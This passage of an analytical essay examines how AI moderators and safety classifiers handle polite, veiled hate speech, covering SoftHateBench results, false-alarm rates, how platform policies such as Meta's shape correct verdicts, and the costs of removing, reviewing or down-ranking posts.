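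The low false-alarm rates inferred for SoftHateBench are therefore compatible with the high rates elsewhere. The most likely explanation is that current models easily recognise praise of a group as harmless but have more trouble with harmless texts that mention a group alongside crime, violence or politics. Legitimate criticism probably causes similar trouble, but nobody seems to have tested this with calm arguments that criticise something about a group without supporting hostility towards it.

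If 50 of 1,000 comments on an immigration forum were veiled hostility, GPT-5-mini would catch about 25 of them at its SoftHateBench detection rate. It would also flag about 44 legitimate comments at a false-alarm rate of 4.6%, or about 170 at a rate of 18%. A moderator could reasonably review the flags at the lower rate. At the higher rate, nearly nine out of ten flags would be mistakes, much like the harmless chat messages that AutoMod holds.

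### Harmless items for a fairer test

A better test would keep SoftHateBench's friendly arguments and add harmless texts that more closely resemble the hostile ones. The examples below are mild and invented.

| Harmless item | Example | Error it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The same argument about something other than a group | "Bars that increase crime harm the community. The new bar increases crime in our town." | Flagging the form of the argument |
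| An unfavourable fact with a constructive conclusion | "Burglaries by young [group] rose last year. The town should reopen its youth club." | Flagging any negative statement about [group] |
| Criticism of a policy | "The state should not fund any religious schools, including those run by [group]." | Treating criticism of a policy as hostility to people |
| A rebuttal | "The councillor says [group] increase crime. Police figures show no such effect." | Flagging a claim that the writer rejects |
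| Criticism from inside the group | "We [group] should let women lead our services." | Ignoring who is speaking |
| A hint or disclaimer in a friendly text | "I'm not religious, but people of that faith have been good neighbours." | Flagging the hint or disclaimer itself |

The second kind is the most important because it shares a negative claim about [group] with soft hate speech but reaches a different conclusion. It is also the hardest to label, because some readers will think the sentence about burglaries is hostile whatever follows it.

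HateCheck checks its labels in a sensible way. Five trained annotators judged each sentence, and Röttger and colleagues removed a sentence if fewer than four agreed with its intended label, along with any others made from the same template. But for soft hate speech, that rule would remove many of the texts that moderators find difficult. It would be better to keep the disputed texts and report them separately, without counting either verdict as an error.

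When people criticise their own group, other members of that group should label the criticism. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general-purpose language models and four moderation systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by at least five people from the relevant community. None of the systems reliably agreed with the community's judgement of which uses were reclaimed, and agreement was worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. Soft hate speech contains no slurs, but the labelling problem is similar. The annotators had to assume the writer belonged to the group, and a system's verdict can fairly be counted as wrong only if the system was given the same information.

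A test of soft hate speech should also give each system the written rule that the annotators used. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) counts some blocked requests as false alarms because they fall outside one of its criteria, but acknowledges that many real services might reasonably block them.

The harmless items should be the same for every group where that makes sense. Wang and Song compared HateCheck sentences that differed only in the group named. Differences in false alarms between groups mostly disappeared, because many had come from reclaimed slurs, which the test includes for only some groups. Differences in misses remained, and one model, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. It often explained these sentences as personal dislike.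 With arguments, swapping the group can turn a true claim into a false or absurd one, so someone would have to check each version.

Matched pairs don't need a special score. Wang and Song found that a model's accuracy on each half of the pairs predicted almost exactly how often it got both texts right. Reporting the detection rate and the false-alarm rate for each kind of item would be enough.

About 460 items of each kind would be enough to measure a false-alarm rate of around 5% to within two percentage points. As with the soft items, no detector should be used to filter them, because the harmless texts it would wrongly reject are the most important ones to include.

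## Deciding whether soft hate speech breaks the rules

A moderator that passes a text has made a mistake only if the rules it enforces required it to flag that text. Three explanations for why moderators catch a smaller share of soft hate speech than of hard hate speech assume that detection failed: moderators rely on surface words, they don't infer what a text implies, and their thresholds are set for open abuse. A fourth explanation is that some of the recorded misses are correct decisions because the rules allow those texts.

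Su and colleagues call their items "policy-compliant", meaning that the texts avoid explicit violations, such as slurs or threats, but still support discriminatory or exclusionary conclusions. Their annotators checked the base items for policy compliance before accepting them. A system that labels one of these items safe therefore agrees with the annotators in one sense, but the benchmark counts this as a miss. This isn't quite a contradiction, because a text can avoid slurs and threats and still break a rule against, for example, supporting segregation.

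### Three sets of rules and one comment

Su and colleagues gave the general-purpose models a very broad instruction. It covers hate speech "or other harmful content" and applies to any identifiable group, including protected ones. Its list is explicitly non-exhaustive, and it makes no exception for political debate, news reporting or criticism of ideas.

Meta's *Hateful conduct*, the policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, is much narrower. It covers direct attacks on people, not concepts or institutions, on the basis of race, ethnicity, national origin, disability, religious affiliation, caste, sexual orientation, sex, gender identity or serious disease. Wealth, class and political opinion are not on the list. The policy sorts attacks into two tiers by severity. Tier 1 includes slurs, dehumanising comparisons and allegations that a group are violent criminals or sexual predators. Tier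 2 includes insults and "calls or support for exclusion or segregation". Meta protects migrants and refugees only from Tier 1 attacks, and it allows criticism of immigration policy.

The safety model Llama Guard 3 has a shorter rule. Its hate category, as Chance and Chang quote it, covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics". This wording doesn't mention exclusion.

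For the calm comment about crime, the verdict depends on both the rule and the identity of [group].

| [Group] | SoftHateBench's instruction | Meta's policy | Llama Guard 3's hate category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A religious minority | Flag | Unclear | Unclear |
| Migrants | Flag | Leave | Unclear |
| The rich | Flag | Leave | Probably leave |

Tier 2 of Meta's policy bans allegations of "basic criminality" against religious minorities, but "[Group] increase crime" could be either such an allegation or a claim about statistics. Meta's ban on supporting exclusion applies only if a moderator holds the writer responsible for a conclusion that the comment leaves unstated. Under Llama Guard's rule, someone has to decide whether such an accusation demeans people.

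For migrants, inferring the conclusion makes no difference on Facebook. Meta's policy puts exclusion in Tier 2, so it appears to allow even an open statement that the town should expel migrants, provided that it doesn't target them by nationality, religion or another protected characteristic. A model that fully understood the argument and applied Meta's policy would therefore allow the comment, and SoftHateBench would count that as a miss.

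The base version of the headscarf example probably wouldn't break Meta's rules either. It reports bans on a garment, and Meta removes attacks on practices or beliefs only when they are likely to contribute to imminent physical harm, intimidation or discrimination.

The rules can't fully explain the pattern, though. Meta treats some words as proxies for protected characteristics, so replacing a group's name with a recognisable hint shouldn't make a forbidden text acceptable. Yet average detection fell by more than ten points between the base and coded-group tiers.

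ShieldGemma flagged far more of the base items than Llama Guard did, which fits the wording of ShieldGemma's hate policy. According to Chance and Chang, that policy explicitly names the promotion of discrimination. But the two models also differ in size and training, so the wording may explain little of the difference.

### Cumulative harm and open debate

Scholars of soft hate speech would object that a rule about individual posts misses the main harm. In Su and colleagues' summary of this literature, soft hate speech makes hostility sound like common sense by linking shared values, such as public safety, to selective claims about a group. A reasonable-sounding argument is easier to repeat than an insult, which many readers discount because it shows that the writer is hostile. Even people who would never use a slur can repeat the argument and deny meaning harm. One such comment may do very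 little, but after thousands of them, expelling [group] may seem like an ordinary policy option, and its members may feel that their neighbours are debating whether to let them stay.

Meta once justified its ban on hate speech partly on similar grounds, saying that such speech "creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion". Open Terms Archive's *Meta removes many hate speech protections* reports that Meta deleted this statement when it rewrote the policy.

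Most of the evidence for cumulative harm is about hate speech in general. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) cites research that associates hate speech with worse mental health and with violence, including attacks on refugees in Germany. Soft hate speech plausibly contributes to these harms, perhaps a great deal, but the research can't show how much because it doesn't separate calm arguments from threats and abuse.

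Defenders of open debate would reply that many of the conclusions soft hate speech argues for are lawful political positions. Parliaments limit immigration, regulate religious dress and tax the rich, and voters need to be free to argue for or against these policies. Meta partly accepts this view. Its current policy notes that people call for exclusion or use insulting language when they discuss transgender rights, immigration or homosexuality, and leaves room for them to do so.

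Judging a post by what it implies can also be unfair to the writer. Someone who posts accurate crime figures to ask for more police could lose the post because a moderator inferred a demand for expulsion. The more a system relies on unstated conclusions, the more often it will punish people for views they don't hold. Lawful speakers may then avoid the subject.

This defence works well for the headscarf report and for an argument to admit fewer migrants. It is much weaker for an argument to expel people from their own town because of their religion. Meta's policy forbids that proposal when someone makes it openly, and a polite tone doesn't change what is being proposed.

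Meta's exceptions are also a poor model of neutral rules for open debate, because they give some groups less protection than others. Meta generally bans allegations of mental illness against protected groups but, citing political and religious discourse, permits them when they concern gender or sexual orientation.

The argument from cumulative harm concerns the effect of thousands of posts, so it gives only a weak reason to punish the writer of any one of them. It gives a better reason to stop a recommendation system from showing the same hostile argument to millions of people.

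### Politics, class and uneven protection

The disagreement matters most on the subjects where detection is worst. Su and colleagues found that detection was hardest for politics and socio-economic class, followed by gender and sexuality. They suggest that hostility on these subjects often takes the form of policy proposals or appeals to values, which resemble legitimate debate.

They published separate results for some target groups. The item counts below are inferred from the percentages, and the averages cover the six general-purpose language models.

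| Target | Items per tier | GPT-5-mini, hard | GPT-5-mini, base | Average, hard | Average, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay and lesbian people | 300 | 96.7% | 84.7% | 95% | 70% |
| Transgender people | 91 | 95.6% | 81.3% | 96% | 60% |
| Women | 300 | 92.0% | 78.3% | 86% | 53% |
| Men | 271 | 88.2% | 69.4% | 82% | 41% |
| Working class | 118 | 83.1% | 64.4% | 79% | 47% |
| Elites | 30 | 73.3% | 20.0% | 68% | 17% |

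GPT-5-mini's detection rate fell by 53 percentage points for elites and by 12 for gay and lesbian people. The elite figures are imprecise because they are based on few detections, which dropped from 22 to 6. The 95% interval for the base rate runs from about 10% to 37%. Still, random variation in which items were chosen is very unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two drops.

Elites are not a protected group under Meta's policy, so a moderator who allowed every argument against them would be applying the policy correctly. Su and colleagues nonetheless call the result for elites a clear failure.

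However, a list of protected groups can't explain the results for class. Meta protects neither elites nor the working class, yet GPT-5-mini flagged 64% of the base items about the working class. Under the model's instruction, both are identifiable groups and should count. A rule about vulnerability would fit the results better. Reddit's policy emphasises attacks on marginalised or vulnerable groups, according to *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?* (Dragomir, 2026), a bachelor's thesis that compares definitions of hate speech. The models may have learned a similar distinction in training. Or the arguments about elites may be milder, for instance if they recommend higher taxes while those about workers recommend taking away the vote.

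The results for men and women are harder to justify. Meta's policy protects both sexes, yet all six models flagged fewer base items about men than about women. DeepSeek-V3.1 flagged 8.5% of the items about men and 26.7% of those about women. Each set has about 300 items, so sample size isn't the problem. If the two sets are equally hostile, the models protect the sexes unevenly under any rule that treats them alike. The items about men are not copies of the items about women, so human readers would need to compare how hostile the two sets are.

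Correct decisions about class can't explain much of the overall drop. About 148 of the 4,745 sets concern elites or the working class, and removing them would raise the average base detection rate of all 12 systems by only about half a point. How much the fourth explanation matters therefore depends mainly on the items about politics, religion, nationality and gender, which nobody appears to have sorted by what a real platform allows.

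### What happens when the definition changes

If systems allow soft hate speech because they apply a narrower rule than the benchmark does, giving them a broader rule should change their decisions. Several studies have varied the rule, but they used short sentences and ordinary posts rather than calm arguments.

Dragomir gave two small models seven definitions of hate speech, including versions based on Meta's policy, Reddit's policy and Croatian criminal law, and tested them on an extended version of HateCheck with 3,728 sentences. Qwen2.5-7B classified 73.7% of the sentences correctly under every definition and 6.1% wrongly under every definition. For the remaining 20.2%, whether it was right depended on the definition. These sentences were mostly borderline or implicit, such as "I care more about the dirt under my shoe than about [group]."

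The Croatian definition, which focuses on public incitement to violence or hatred, had opposite effects on the two models.

| Model | Definition | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reddit | 3% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Croatian law | 18% | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B | Reddit | 6% | 32% |
| Llama-3-8B | Croatian law | 2% | 47% |

Qwen became more lenient and Llama stricter. An operator who adopted a legal definition to protect lawful speech would get that effect from Qwen and the opposite from Llama. Qwen may have been right more often than the table shows, because Dragomir kept the original labels throughout. A contemptuous sentence that incites nobody therefore still counted as hateful under the Croatian definition.

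Naming the missing kind of hostility in the prompt helps only some models. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) broke 20 existing definitions into parts and recombined them in prompts for three older models. Adding a list of hostile acts, including calls for exclusion, to the basic definition changed macro-F1 by at most 2.5 points in either direction on any of three datasets. Explaining that hate speech can be implicit or coded raised Mistral-7B's macro-F1 by up to 4.9 points, made almost no difference to Flan-T5 and slightly lowered Llama-3-8B's score on every dataset. Adding a statement of exceptions also helped Mistral, cutting its errors on misleading harmless sentences from 34.8% to 23.3%.

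A model may also stick to its original verdict when the operator's policy calls for a different one. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) first asked two small models to remove or allow 500 posts with no policy. They then supplied either a permissive policy, which removed only explicit dehumanisation, or a strict one, which removed anything offensive. The models changed between 48% and 73% of the verdicts that supposedly conflicted with the policy.

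These figures are a poor measure of how well models follow a policy. The two sets of conflicts add up to all 500 posts, so Barreto and colleagues seem to have counted every post that a model allowed by default as conflicting with the strict policy. Their results by type of post imply that 99 of the 127 posts Llama-3.1-8B had allowed were neither hateful nor offensive, so the strict policy should have changed at most 28 verdicts, but it changed 61. At least 33 harmless posts therefore went from allowed to removed, and the study's main measure counts these as successes. This suggests that a stricter prompt could catch more soft hate speech and still make moderation worse.

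More detailed guidance can improve accuracy. In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with the written definitions from two datasets. On HateXplain, the model labelled 40.9% of non-hateful posts about protected groups as hate speech. On SBIC, its errors were mostly failures to detect implied bias. They then used labelled examples to write about ten decision rules for each dataset, with exceptions that the model had to check before looking for violations.

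The false-alarm rate on HateXplain fell to 16.8%. On SBIC, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 80.0%, but false alarms on posts about the tracked groups rose from 7.4% to 18.5% (from two to five of 27 posts). With so few posts, this is only weak evidence that better detection of implied bias leads to more false alarms. The gains on both datasets also required examples of the annotators' decisions, which a written policy alone doesn't provide.

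Chance and Chang also added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory slurs to their prompts. The models used the definitions' vocabulary in their explanations, but their decisions changed less. When ShieldGemma's policy included a statement that reclaimed slurs were not violations, its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Because scores fell for both, much of the effect resembled a change of threshold.

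A direct test of the fourth explanation would have people label the SoftHateBench items under Meta's policy and then give systems the same policy. If half of the base items broke the policy, a perfect moderator would score 50% on that tier, and the average of 43.5% would look much less alarming. The systems could still flag the wrong items, so the test would have to compare verdicts item by item.

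### Remove, review, reduce reach or leave

A platform has more choices than removing a post or ignoring it, and each choice makes a different error expensive.

| Action | Cost if the post is legitimate | Cost if the post is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it | A lawful argument disappears, and others may avoid the subject | Little further exposure |
| Send it to human review | A reviewer's time, and a delay if the post is held | The post may spread before anyone decides |
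| Reduce its reach | Fewer people see it, perhaps without the writer knowing | Some people still see it |
| Leave it | None | The argument keeps spreading |

A simple calculation shows how certain a system should be before it acts. Let $p$ be the probability that a post breaks the rules, $b$ the harm that an action prevents if it does, and $c$ the harm that the action causes if it doesn't. Acting is worthwhile when

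$$p\,b > (1-p)\,c \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If wrongly removing a post does four times as much harm as correct removal prevents, a platform should remove a post only when it is more than 80% likely to break the rules. If reducing a post's reach prevents half as much harm as removing it, and wrongly reducing it does an eighth as much harm as wrongful removal, the required probability falls to 50%. Annotators found hostility in 64% of the veiled texts, and a real platform would also have many harmless posts that resemble them. Under these assumptions, automatically removing such texts would be hard to defend.

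Tonneau and colleagues found that automatic removal performs badly even for hate speech as Twitter's policy defined it. They used 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, labelled by trained native speakers. No threshold gave both a high detection rate and a low share of mistaken flags. GPT-5.1 caught much of the hate speech, but most of what it flagged was not hateful.

The older classifiers were more useful for deciding what human reviewers should read first. About half of the hateful tweets were in the 3.2% with the highest scores. Only 0.29% of all tweets were hateful, so reviewers would find roughly one hateful tweet in every 22 they read from that group, far more than in a random sample. In a simulation, the moderators Twitter reported having would have prevented only 24.5% of exposure to hate speech on average. Preventing 80% of exposure to hate speech in English would have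 cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue.

A calm argument may score too low to reach a reviewer, so a platform could also find posts to review in other ways, such as through user reports or random checks of posts about disputed subjects. Reviewers would also need examples of earlier decisions, because Meta's wording alone doesn't make clear whether "[group] increase crime" alleges criminality.

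Past decisions can help software too. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested two systems that return a choice and a probability instead of written text. One of their tests divided Facebook's hate speech policy into 41 labels. Similar past cases generally helped one system, Jev, select the right rule, and in several settings its confidence was useful for deciding which posts to send to human reviewers. The other system, Laya, often just flagged more or fewer posts when given past cases, without getting better at distinguishing violations from harmless posts.

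The argument from cumulative harm best supports reducing a post's reach, which limits repetition without banning the view it expresses. Tonneau and colleagues recommend this as a way to protect users while preserving free expression, though they found no evidence that Twitter had used it to limit the most severe hate speech. Platforms should tell writers when they reduce a post's reach, because writers can't appeal against a decision they don't know about.

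Leaving a post up is the correct decision when the published rules allow it, as Meta's appear to for the crime comment about migrants. The harm from leaving it up falls on the group the post targets. A platform that considers this harm too great should change its written policy before it tunes its detector, because users can't follow a rule that exists only in the software.
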